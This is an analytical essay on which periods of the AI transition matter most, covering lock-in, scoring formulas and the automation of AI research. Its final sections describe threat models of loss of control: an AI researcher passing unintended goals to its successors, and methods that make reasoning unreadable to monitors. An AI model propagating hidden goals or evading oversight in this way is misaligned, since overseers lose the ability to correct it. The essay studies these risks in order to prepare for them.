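# Ranking the Critical Junctures of the AI Transition by Stakes, Tractability and Warning Time

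## Candidate junctures and the three tests

Researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence often use "AI transition" to mean the years in which AI systems go from helping people with their work to doing most of it, including scientific research, administration and defence. Some expect a few periods in those years to matter far more than the rest. For instance, one company or government might gain a lead that nobody else can close, or states might sign a treaty that outlasts everyone who negotiated it. A juncture is a period of this kind, in which choices or events settle arrangements that are hard to change afterwards. People who want to prepare have limited time and money, so they need a way to decide which junctures deserve attention first.

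Historical institutionalism is a branch of political science that explains today's laws and organisations through the sequence of past events. Its scholars commonly describe long stable periods separated by brief phases of flux, which they call critical junctures. In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Capoccia and Kelemen complained that their colleagues used the term loosely. They defined a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect the outcome than they are before or after it. "Short" is relative to the process that follows, so a decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for an outcome one year later.

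Capoccia and Kelemen use an example from the economist Brian Arthur, who imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers pick a side of the road more or less at random. Once one side gets ahead, each further driver has more reason to join it, until everyone does. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that early events select an outcome and later behaviour reinforces it. Capoccia and Kelemen accept the reinforcement but doubt the random start, because in Europe political decisions often determined the side of the road. Paris adopted an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to the Netherlands, Germany, Poland and elsewhere. *Critical junctures* (Capoccia, 2016) also emphasises uncertain situations in which the decisions of important actors select the path.

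Much of this applies to AI. A juncture is critical for a particular institution, and a crisis that remakes a country's party system may leave its constitution unchanged, so a claim that AI will bring "a juncture" is incomplete without a named institution. A juncture also need not lead to change. Capoccia studied European democracies between the wars that came close to collapse and recovered, and a scholar who left out such near misses would misjudge which decisions mattered. Capoccia and Kelemen also exclude tipping points, where a slow cause builds until it passes a threshold, because no single period then gives anyone's choices unusual weight. This exclusion is a problem for some of the AI cases, above all the economy's falling need for human labour, which may have no such period.

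### Lock-in

Political scientists mostly work with decades and centuries. Some writers on AI consider far longer periods and use the term "lock-in". Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) is a study by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Forethought researches how to handle very rapid AI progress. The study defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It defines a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if its long-run course was notably uncertain before then, and only a much smaller set of outcomes has a non-trivial probability afterwards.

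Lock-in is a large and lasting fall in uncertainty about how something will turn out. Human extinction is one example. Another is a future in which separate groups send settlers into space in different directions and can never again make a decision together. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most concerned with global value lock-in, after which the values of all powerful actors fall within a much narrower range than before and will very probably stay within it.

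*What is lock-in?*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, compares several other definitions. One calls a property locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Another, from Riedel's earlier work, requires a single top-level decision-maker with stable values. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes features that are almost impossible to change, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid that wording because it depends on whose options count. For example, an AI system built to dislike a certain change might be able to make it but never do so.

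In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill also objects to the term "lock-in". He argues that it suggests a society can't change course, while in the central cases its rulers could change course but won't. Lock-in doesn't require a society to stop changing, either. If the United States rather than China became the one dominant power after the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), its form of government might change many times, and the early result could still make the distant future better or worse. MacAskill thinks the uncertainty definition is the best available, but he sees no clear threshold in it, because nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable". He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that could easily have failed to happen, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's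 lifetime, and that predictably change the expected value of the future.

Neither term implies that the result is bad, since people might want to make basic human rights permanent. Finnveden and his colleagues concede that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to make today's best guess permanent from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and remains open to argument.

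### Why advanced AI might make arrangements last

MacAskill argues that advanced AI could bring lasting stability by removing the main causes of past change. The obvious objection is that empires, religions and constitutions have all changed or vanished. He answers by comparing history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but still leaves the ball in one slot.

If a single dominant power wanted to keep a constitution in force indefinitely, its leaders could train an AGI to understand the constitution and have the goal of enforcing it. They could give the AGI the means to do so, for example by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when in doubt. They could store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network, in several places so that no single fire or bomb would destroy them all. The working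 systems would change as they learned, so the leaders could periodically load an unchanged copy of the original to check that those systems still had the goal. MacAskill compares this with a Supreme Court that could conjure up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and question them directly.

Storage is the easy part. If each copy of a file has an independent 1% chance of an error at a given place, a majority vote among three copies reduces the chance of a wrong reading to about 0.03%, and a vote among five reduces it to about 0.001%. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that this chance falls exponentially with the number of copies. The errors must be independent, so the copies have to be far apart.

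Drift is harder to exclude. An AI system that runs a country has to keep learning, and if its values are spread across many habits of thought, as human values seem to be, then learning may shift them. The three suggest frequently resetting the system to a tested state. For hard decisions, they suggest starting several fresh copies of the original, briefing each one differently and comparing the verdicts. A regime that feared drift enough could also ban lines of inquiry that unsettle its goal. The three consider this part of their argument less certain than the part about storage. It also assumes some solution to alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. A regime without rivals would face an easier version of that problem, because it could use slow and costly methods and forbid all others. If people deploy AGI widely without solving alignment, the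 three expect loss of control rather than politics as usual, with AI systems pursuing goals that people did not choose and can no longer correct.

Death also makes it harder for a regime to become permanent. A ruler could avoid this limit by uploading his mind or training a close imitation of it, and MacAskill imagines a Stalin who fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. How much ageing limits rulers today is less clear. Finnveden and his colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, a longer life does little for a ruler who still has to fear coups and invasions, so escaping death would need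 to be combined with the other mechanisms to work.

Societies also change partly because each generation differs from its parents. After AGI, most new minds would probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody chose. A dictator whose subjects were designed to approve of him would not need secret police to suppress dissent. Even without a dictator, the moral opinions of the first designers would persist if each generation designed the next to agree with it. People might also fix their own beliefs, as when a believer chooses to become permanently unable to doubt.

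Outsiders also ended many regimes that hoped to last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years. A world government or a single unrivalled power would have no outsiders to fear. Lasting defence-dominance, when technology makes holding territory much easier than seizing it, would have a similar effect, since each rival could keep whatever it started with. MacAskill thinks star systems might be defensible in this way, though on Earth the advantage that castles and trenches gave defenders always wore off. A reader of his summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, doubted that several undying powers with conflicting values would ever settle down, since they might keep fighting and undergo a kind of natural selection. This is a serious objection wherever no single power wins and attacking stays easy.

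A regime could start with only some of these tools. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years, uses that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and uses those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. The last chance to stop such a government may therefore come well before any permanent lock-in exists.

Whether anyone would do this is a separate question. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue mainly that very stable institutions are feasible, and they accept that almost nobody may want one that its founders could not later change. Holden Karnofsky relied on the idea in a series of essays about why this century may be the most important in history, but he calls it a weak point of his case in *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes. MacAskill is more confident that someone would try, because rulers have tried to entrench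 themselves throughout history and he sees no reason for them to stop when they have better tools.

### Six candidates

Several periods in the AI transition might turn out to be junctures in this sense.

- AI systems may take over the work of designing better AI systems, so that each generation speeds up the next. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years and bring hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession.

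- Whoever commands the most capable AI systems, whether a head of state or a few people inside a company, may no longer need the soldiers and officials who could once refuse an order. MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by such people among their "grand challenges", alongside takeover by AI itself.

- States could agree limits on dangerous AI, or shares in its benefits, while few developers can build it and nobody knows who will come out ahead. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) defends early deals on the ground that some bargains attract both sides only while neither knows the result.

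- Employers need workers and governments need the taxes on their wages, which gives ordinary people an income and some leverage over both. According to the essay *Forging A New AGI Social Contract*, AI that can replace much human labour will soon put this bargain under strain.

- Officials and military planners may come to lean on AI advice until they can neither check it nor do without it. In *Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay on research priorities posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, the writers say that nobody can afford to wait and find out which checks and balances fail once AI plays a large part in society.

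- Early rules about who may claim orbits, planets and stars, and about whether digital minds have rights, could bind populations far larger than the one that wrote them. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise both subjects, and in November 2026 Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed on Forethought's podcast whether the United States, which could have around 99% of the world's launch capacity once SpaceX's Starship is flying, might lock its rivals out of space.

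Each of the six junctures has published advocates, and they are useful to compare because they differ so much in what they would settle and in what anyone can do about them beforehand. They also involve different institutions, since command over AI affects who holds power and the need for labour affects what everyone else can bargain with. The junctures may overlap or feed into one another. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) points out that the biggest challenges need not come first, and that earlier effects of AI may have changed the world considerably by the time they arrive.

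### Three questions to ask of each

Someone deciding where to put effort can ask the same three things about any juncture.

- Stakes: how much of the long-run outcome would it settle, and how hard would the result be to reverse?
- Tractability: how much would an extra unit of work done now change the outcome?
- Warning time: how long would people have between a recognisable sign of the juncture and the point of no return, the last time at which they could still change the result?

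The three tests can rank the same dangers differently. Suppose a family lives beside a river, in a house with an old pipe inside one wall. A flood could destroy the house. The forecast would give a day or two of notice, which is enough time to carry the valuables upstairs but not to build an embankment, which would take the town years. The pipe can do far less damage, and a plumber could replace it in an afternoon. But a slow leak shows no sign until a stain spreads across the plaster, and by then the beams behind it may have rotted. The flood ranks first on stakes and the leak on tractability. The flood also gives more warning, but that helps only with preparations that take less than two days. A family with one free afternoon and no forecast of rain should probably call the plumber, even though the river is the greater danger.

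AI strategists run into the same split. MacAskill thinks that the first allocation of star systems could shape who holds them indefinitely, which would make the stakes of space about as high as they could be. *Which questions can't we punt?* recommends postponing most work on space governance, along with AI welfare and coups that rely on very strong AI. It accepts that some of these questions may ultimately matter more, but argues that later researchers with AI help will have far more capacity to answer them. Both positions can be right, since MacAskill's claim is about stakes and the essay's is about what present work can add. A commenter thought the essay went too far in postponing AI welfare, because bad norms about the treatment of AI systems might take hold before later researchers get to them.

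## How to score a juncture

To weigh MacAskill's claim about space against the advice to postpone the subject, a strategist needs a scale for each test and a way to combine the scales. Writers on AI risk have proposed both. Most of their inputs are rough guesses, but the method shows which guess would have to change to reverse a ranking.

### Stakes

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, his essay for Forethought, MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. The variance is large when possible futures differ greatly in value and nobody can tell which will come about. If the value of the long-run future depended on three independent coin tosses of equal importance, and one toss happened this century, the variance would fall by a third. MacAskill attributes most of the fall to events other than human extinction or AI takeover.

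MacAskill's figure of a third is his own judgement, and he shows no calculation behind it, but it is still useful as a limit. If the junctures are independent, the shares of variance they settle cannot add up to more than a third, so someone who thinks six junctures would each settle a tenth has gone well over MacAskill's total.

The estimate is part of MacAskill's answer to people who think that the effects of present actions, apart from extinction, fade over long periods. He doubts that extinction is so different. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he sees about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of space. Preventing extinction would then mostly determine who lives here, and it might be worth 75% less than it first appears. The stakes of any juncture are likewise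 the gap between the outcome people want and what would otherwise happen.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a more explicit scale in their Forethought paper on the intelligence explosion. Its lower mark is the value of immediate, painless human extinction, and its upper mark is the value of a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together for the best outcome. They call a development a "grand challenge" if decisions about how to handle it change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the distance between them.

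That threshold is deliberately low. An existential risk, as Toby Ord defines it, threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, but a grand challenge can have lower stakes, such as a technology that would let a totalitarian regime keep 1% of all resources forever. If the regime's existence meant losing about 1% of the scale, decisions that changed its probability by ten percentage points would just reach the threshold. MacAskill and Moorhouse also count a global tyranny that a revolution could still overthrow, provided the revolution was very unlikely. Their definition doesn't presuppose that the distant future matters, so someone who cares only about the next few decades can apply it too. Ranking the items that meet the threshold requires the scale itself.

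A juncture can score high only if its result would last. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky accepts that technology could remove most of the forces that undid past rulers, but he is less sure that it could remove competition between societies, since governments with advanced technology could still attack each other.

Competition might still end in the ways MacAskill describes, through a single unrivalled power or through territory that is easy to defend. Karnofsky also thinks the great powers might agree to divide up the galaxy. Even if competition continued, its outcome could be predictable, because the most aggressive and hardest-working beings would tend to spread. Karnofsky adds that a society that rejects lock-in has to keep rejecting it, while a few years under leaders who favour it could be enough to make it permanent.

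Karnofsky thinks this century could be the last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different, even if nothing ever locks in. Without lock-in, the century would still be important, but particular arrangements would have lower stakes because later generations could undo them. Someone who gives a treaty or a regime a 20% chance of lasting should count only about a fifth of its long-run stakes. Human extinction needs no such discount because nobody can reverse it, so doubts about lock-in are a reason to favour work on preventing extinction over work on institutions.

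The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection in *High risk, low reward*. He argues that a high chance of extinction this century can make preventing it less valuable, because a civilisation that survives one dangerous century may well die in the next. People who believe the chance is high usually treat it as a reason to spend more on prevention.

In his simplest model, every century has the same value and the same risk. At a risk of 20% per century, the expected future is worth only four more centuries like this one, and at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains a tenth of a century, whatever the starting risk. If the risk is 20%, the cut adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth five centuries (this one and the expected four after it). If the risk is 2%, the cut adds only 0.2 points, but survival is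 worth fifty centuries. Cutting the risk by one full percentage point instead gains ten times as much when the starting risk is 2% as when it is 20%.

Thorstad thinks his opponents' best reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which says that risk is high now but will soon become very low. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the later risk is 0.01%, it is worth 160. But if the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the value falls back to a tenth of a century in either case. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a short dangerous period (growing wisdom, growing wealth and the settlement of space) and finds none of them convincing.

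Thorstad leaves out a fourth possibility, which he mentions in a footnote, that advanced AI might end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage the risks. He says the question needs more space than one paper allows. It is the main question for AI junctures. If AI can enforce a settlement for ever, as MacAskill believes, later risk could be very low and the stakes of the period before the settlement very high. If it can't, Thorstad's low values are harder to avoid. A lasting settlement may be a bad one, in which case the high stakes are a reason to prevent it.

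Thorstad's argument would do little to change the ranking of junctures, because constant danger after this century would shrink the stakes of nearly every juncture this century by a similar proportion. The argument would matter more to someone choosing between AI and global poverty.

### Tractability

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked whether people working on AI safety should prepare for AI that comes soon or decades later. His answer starts from how the chance of success grows with the amount of work, a relationship he had discussed in an earlier post, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*.

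Suppose a problem has a fixed difficulty. Work achieves nothing until the total reaches that level, and then the problem is solved. Nobody knows the level, even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt proposes treating each doubling of the total as equally likely to reach it, between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest y. The chance that the first z units of work are enough is then

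ln(z/x) / ln(y/x),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The extra chance from one more unit is the slope of this curve, 1/(z × ln(y/x)). Other people will go on working until the deadline, so the right value for z is the total that everyone will have done by then, which he calls r. One more unit of work is therefore worth an amount proportional to 1/r.

For example, suppose a problem might take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years. Each doubling of the work done adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. If the field will put in 100 researcher-years before the deadline, one more adds about 0.11 points. If it will put in 1,000, one more adds about 0.011.

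The assumption of logarithmic returns depends on not knowing how hard a problem is, so it can fail where people know more. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, but raising the total from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because making and delivering billions of doses costs far more. Cotton-Barratt notes that the assumption also fails when a slow, predictable method is sure to work eventually, because success becomes much likelier as total spending nears the cost of that method. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses logarithmic returns to question claims that one cause is 100 times more tractable than another. Such a claim implies that the favoured cause is unusually easy, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that there is no feasible plan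 for the other cause.

To compare early and late AI, Cotton-Barratt multiplies three ratios. S stands for AI arriving within 20 years of 2015 and L for AI arriving 20 to 70 years after it:

value of work on S / value of work on L = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is the relevance of work done now, and r is the total work on the problem by the deadline. The last ratio is inverted because each extra unit of work is worth less when the total is larger. Cotton-Barratt collected colleagues' estimates and used the medians. Early AI was about a fifth as likely as late AI (0.22), present work was somewhat more relevant to it (1.5), and late AI would receive ten times as much work in total (10). The product is 3.3, so an extra unit of direct work on early AI was worth about three times as much as one on late AI.

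This calculation treats other people's work as fixed. Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite extreme, in which work attracts more work and the total on each problem grows exponentially. Someone who adds 1% to all the work done so far leaves the total 1% higher at every later date. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same chance of success whether the total is large or small, so it no longer matters that late AI will receive more work. The comparison now depends on the amount of work needed to add 1% today, and so on how much people have already done. His colleagues' median guess was that late AI had received three times as much. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on late AI about 1.5 times as valuable.

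Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two. He concludes that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude, and that work on late AI is useful mainly for attracting more work. He thinks the models weakly support a greater focus on early AI, where people may be investing too little. These conclusions rest on little data, with only five to eight guesses behind each median. Using the lowest guess for every input in the first calculation gives a ratio of about 0.12, and using the highest gives about 150. The guesses are also old, and half of the "early" period has now passed, so the models' structure has held up better than their numbers.

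Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) challenges the habit of favouring early scenarios. Its example is a strong AI safety community in China, which would take a long time to build and would matter more if advanced AI is further away. People can't always safely postpone such work, so a later deadline may still call for an early start. Forethought's summary, *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, describes the piece as a rough research note.

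The factor n can be very small because people are "nearsighted" about time, as Ord puts it in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of one kind of AI may learn that the danger lay in another kind, or that ordinary commercial research would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done far in advance has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

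Ord still favours starting some kinds of work early. Changing course helps more the earlier it happens. People who are trained sooner can use that training for longer, and an hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so extra staff in the final year can't make up for a late start. Ord is least sure of this last point and doesn't know how many years ahead such research must begin. His advice for the decade after 2014 was to build general capacity first and leave most research on specific risks until later.

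### One formula for several junctures

Cotton-Barratt's appendix compares any two existential risks in the same way. Since all of them would be catastrophes of the same kind, he has no need for a separate measure of stakes. Junctures differ in how much they would settle, so the comparison between them needs one more factor. The following extension is this reference's own:

value of an extra unit of work now ∝ p × s × n / r

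The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". For each juncture, p is the probability that it arrives, s is its stakes as a share of the long-run outcome, n is the relevance of present work, and r is the total work that will take effect before the point of no return. The formula leaves out the derivation's ln(y/x) term, which represents the range of possible difficulty. Cotton-Barratt drops it too. The term is only twice as large for a problem whose difficulty might span six factors of ten as for one whose difficulty might span three.

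Here is an example with invented numbers, with r in researcher-years.

| Juncture | p | s | n | r | p × s × n / r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.00015 |
| B, no clear warning | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 0.0003 |
| B, after a clear warning | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.00003 |

Juncture A is more likely than B and would settle three times as much, so its expected stakes (p × s) are five times greater. But ten times as many people will work on A, so an extra researcher-year on B is worth twice as much. Now suppose that B will give long warning and that people will then rush to prepare, raising the number working on it to 1,000, the same as for A. An extra researcher-year on A is then worth five times as much as one on B. Anyone who expects the rush should discount work on B now, because it will be a small part of a large total.

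Relevance could also reverse the ranking. Without a warning, B ranks above A only if n for B is above one half, and Ord's guess of a tenth for distant problems would put A well ahead. The formula also treats the junctures as separate, but the result of one may change the probability of the next. If the main effect of present work is to recruit more workers, the work done to date should replace r, as in Cotton-Barratt's second calculation.

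The total is often very uncertain, mainly because AI systems may do much of the work later. Cotton-Barratt points out that the right quantity is then the average of 1/r. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a juncture will receive 100 researcher-years and a 90% chance that AI will raise the total to the equivalent of a million. The average total is about 900,000, which makes present work look nearly worthless. But the average of 1/r is about 0.001, one-tenth of what it would be if AI never helped. A commenter on *Which questions can't we punt?* also discounted present work by a factor of ten for a 90% chance of large amounts of AI work, and concluded that this should affect the choice of topic without ruling any topic out.

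### Warning time

Warning time changes the score through r, because warnings lead more people to work on the problem. It changes the score only if their work can take effect before the point of no return. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover* (2020) that people planning careers around AI risk should care about this point, when they lose the ability to reduce the risk, and that it might come years before any AI system holds political power.

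He gives three ways this could happen. A company might have a very capable AI that it has contained but can't align, while competitors who ignore warnings are about to build their own. Weak AI systems might become so profitable that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow them down. Or AI that is good at little except persuasion might divide public debate so badly that no government takes the risk seriously. In each case it would already be too late, even though nothing that looked like a takeover had happened.

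Kokotajlo accepts that influence may decline over several years, and that the decline may have already started. If so, a single date for its loss is an approximation. Estimating a separate date for each preparation is more precise, since the chances to pass a law, recruit officials and redesign a system will end at different times.

In a Forethought essay, MacAskill describes lock-in escape velocity, in which a government uses each period of security to obtain a longer one. The point of no return is then the first successful step. He suspects that such a step is already possible, and suggests that the founders of the United States may have taken one. If their country reaches superintelligence first and builds lasting institutions on their ideas, some choices made in the 1780s will have shaped the far future, though nobody living then could have recognised this. This is speculation, and it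 depends on a chain of later events that could each go differently, but it shows that stakes can be high even when there is no warning time.

Anyone scoring a juncture has to compare its warning time with lead time, the time a preparation takes to become effective. Suppose a clear sign will appear two years before the point of no return. A government could draft emergency guidance in six months, so it can wait for the sign. An inspectorate might need five years to win legal powers, hire staff and learn the work, so the government would have to start it three years before the sign appears. The same warning time can therefore be long enough for one preparation but too short for another.

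Starting before the sign appears means acting on weak evidence, so some alarms will be false. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and saves $20 million if the danger is real. It is worth taking whenever the chance of danger exceeds 5%. If the chance is 10%, nine such precautions in ten will prove unnecessary and look like mistakes. Cotton-Barratt thinks this discourages people from preparing for early AI. Someone may be right to give early AI a 1% chance, but if it doesn't come, the chance will seem in hindsight to have been almost zero, and few people want to spend twenty years on work that will probably look wasted. He also warns that a loud movement predicting imminent AI could look silly when the date passed, making it harder to get attention for the more likely later danger. Estimates of the harm from a false alarm should include that loss of credibility.

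Governments face the same problem, with more at stake whether they act early or wait. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. A premature rule can become a small juncture of its own, which is a reason to prefer early measures that a later government can easily repeal.

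Better evidence can also reveal a warning sign earlier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that policymakers set up ways for the leading AI developers to report what they observe, so that researchers can study shared risks. If a company had to report an early sign that outsiders would otherwise notice a year later, they would gain a year of warning. Reporting has a lead time too, because officials must agree on what companies should disclose and hire people who can interpret it. It therefore helps only if officials set it up before the sign appears.

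## Automation of AI research

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began to publish figures on how much of its research AI systems do. These figures are an early version of the reporting that the Singapore Consensus recommends. They also track a juncture that could determine the timing of the other five, because a sharp speed-up in AI progress would leave people less time to deal with what follows.

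### The loop and its threshold

A company can improve its AI models by training them with more computing power, or "compute", which means buying more chips, or by finding better algorithms, which get more out of the chips it already has. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

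AI systems can do a growing share of the work of finding these algorithms, and this creates a loop. A company uses its current model to find a better training method, then uses that method to train a more capable model on the same chips. The new model is also better at research, so it finds the next improvement sooner. Since only the software changes, nobody has to build a factory before the next round can start.

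Almost every technology helps to improve itself a little, but progress usually doesn't keep accelerating, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has needed more and more researchers.

Forethought's work on a "software intelligence explosion" compares these two effects. Davidson and Houlden use r for the returns to software research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of research those chips can do. This feedback loop accelerates if r is above 1, because each doubling of research effort then more than doubles software efficiency.

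For example, suppose research effort doubles once. If r is 2, efficiency rises fourfold, which raises effort fourfold, which raises efficiency a further sixteenfold. If r is 0.5, efficiency rises by 41%, effort rises by the same 41%, and the next gain in efficiency is only 19%. The gains soon become negligible, and efficiency levels off at about twice its starting value. The other inputs to Davidson and Houlden's model are how much research speeds up when AI systems first take it over, how far software is from its limits, and how much less each extra researcher adds when many work in parallel.

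AI systems don't yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, derive a more general condition. The loop sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1.

Each term is a ratio of percentage changes, and the return to research plays the same role as r. The economists estimate this return at 1 by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which triples each year, by the growth of research effort, which also roughly triples. They measure capability with an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many test scores. Past models suggest a value of about 6.5 for the last term, so the middle term must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model that scores one point higher on the index, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude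 Opus 4.8, must make research about 15% more productive.

The economists also estimate the actual gain per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have reported in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

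Another plausible input would reverse that conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. With that figure, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, below the estimated 9%. Other evidence supports the original conclusion. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Even a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4% a point, short of either threshold. Research effort may also have grown faster than the economists assume, which would lower the return. In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of advanced AI systems, two of the economists describe the calculation as a very loose first draft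 and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Why it might stall

An acceleration could start and then run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent working on an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples and has so far taken the low-hanging ones. METR tested a similar idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each further 1% took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 on an already highly optimised version, and The Decoder reported that they made only small contributions. At METR's uncertain estimate of the cost of human work, $10,000 would buy an improvement of about 4%.

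Some parts of the work also leave little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. If two processes each use half of the compute and AI can improve only one of them, total compute use can fall by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", periods of acceleration that end when the part AI has not improved becomes the bottleneck.

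Experiments could be another bottleneck, since even researchers with many good ideas need chips to test them. By one estimate, OpenAI used 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. Some better algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case a company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't make full use of them.

Ord thinks AI self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded on 2 July 2026, he says this depends largely on what kind of work AI progress needs. Progress may come mostly from hill climbing, which means making small changes and keeping the ones that help, and current models may be able to do that. But it may also need rare creative ideas, such as building intelligence from networks of simple connected units, and models haven't yet shown that they can produce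 those. Ord also thinks models are less capable than they look. He expects at least one blatant error in every hour of conversation with a leading model, plus others that only a specialist would notice.

He gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could at least double the speed of scientific progress and could take over the world if it wanted to. But he takes an explosion seriously and says he can't rule out transformative AI within nine months. His median is therefore compatible with preparing now, especially since he thinks even a temporary speed-up could add to the danger.

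### What it would settle

If the loop did accelerate, it could determine the goals of the most capable AI systems. An AI system that does most of the research also does much to shape its successor. It may write the training examples, grade the answers and choose which version to keep. If it has a goal that nobody intended, it could pass that goal on deliberately, or by accident because its idea of a good answer reflects the goal. Its successor would then do the same for the next system. After a few rounds, engineers might be using tools written by earlier systems in the same line to check systems they can't understand.

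The worst outcome is loss of control. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that AI able to build its own successors might increase this risk, and argues that securing and monitoring such systems would matter much more. Cunningham and colleagues add that a sudden jump in ability would leave less time to put safeguards in place.

Speed could also tempt companies to give up existing safeguards. Many current models work through a problem in written steps, known as a chain of thought, which people can read for signs of trouble. Ord calls this an extraordinary and unexpected safety advantage. He thinks research that made AI reasoning unreadable in exchange for a meaningful gain in ability could be among the most harmful ever conducted. An automated researcher that looked only for higher scores might find such a method, and its company would then have to turn down a real advantage to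 keep the reasoning readable.

The loop could also determine who leads. If a company six months ahead of a rival starts to do research ten times as fast, it will make five years of progress, at today's pace, in the next six months. The Decoder describes one of Anthropic's scenarios, in which people still direct the work but a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. A faster loop would raise the stakes of who inside the company or the state commands the AI systems, which is a separate juncture.

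A large lead in research might take a while to turn into power in other areas. Ord compares a superintelligent system fresh from a data centre to a brilliant new graduate who could get an entry-level job anywhere but couldn't yet run a large company, because some skills come only from experience. He estimates that such a system would need between six months and 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI is more likely to accelerate first in work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and coding. Rivals might then have time to catch up before the leader could use its advantage widely. This delay is less of a reason to discount loss of control, because by definition people could no longer correct it.

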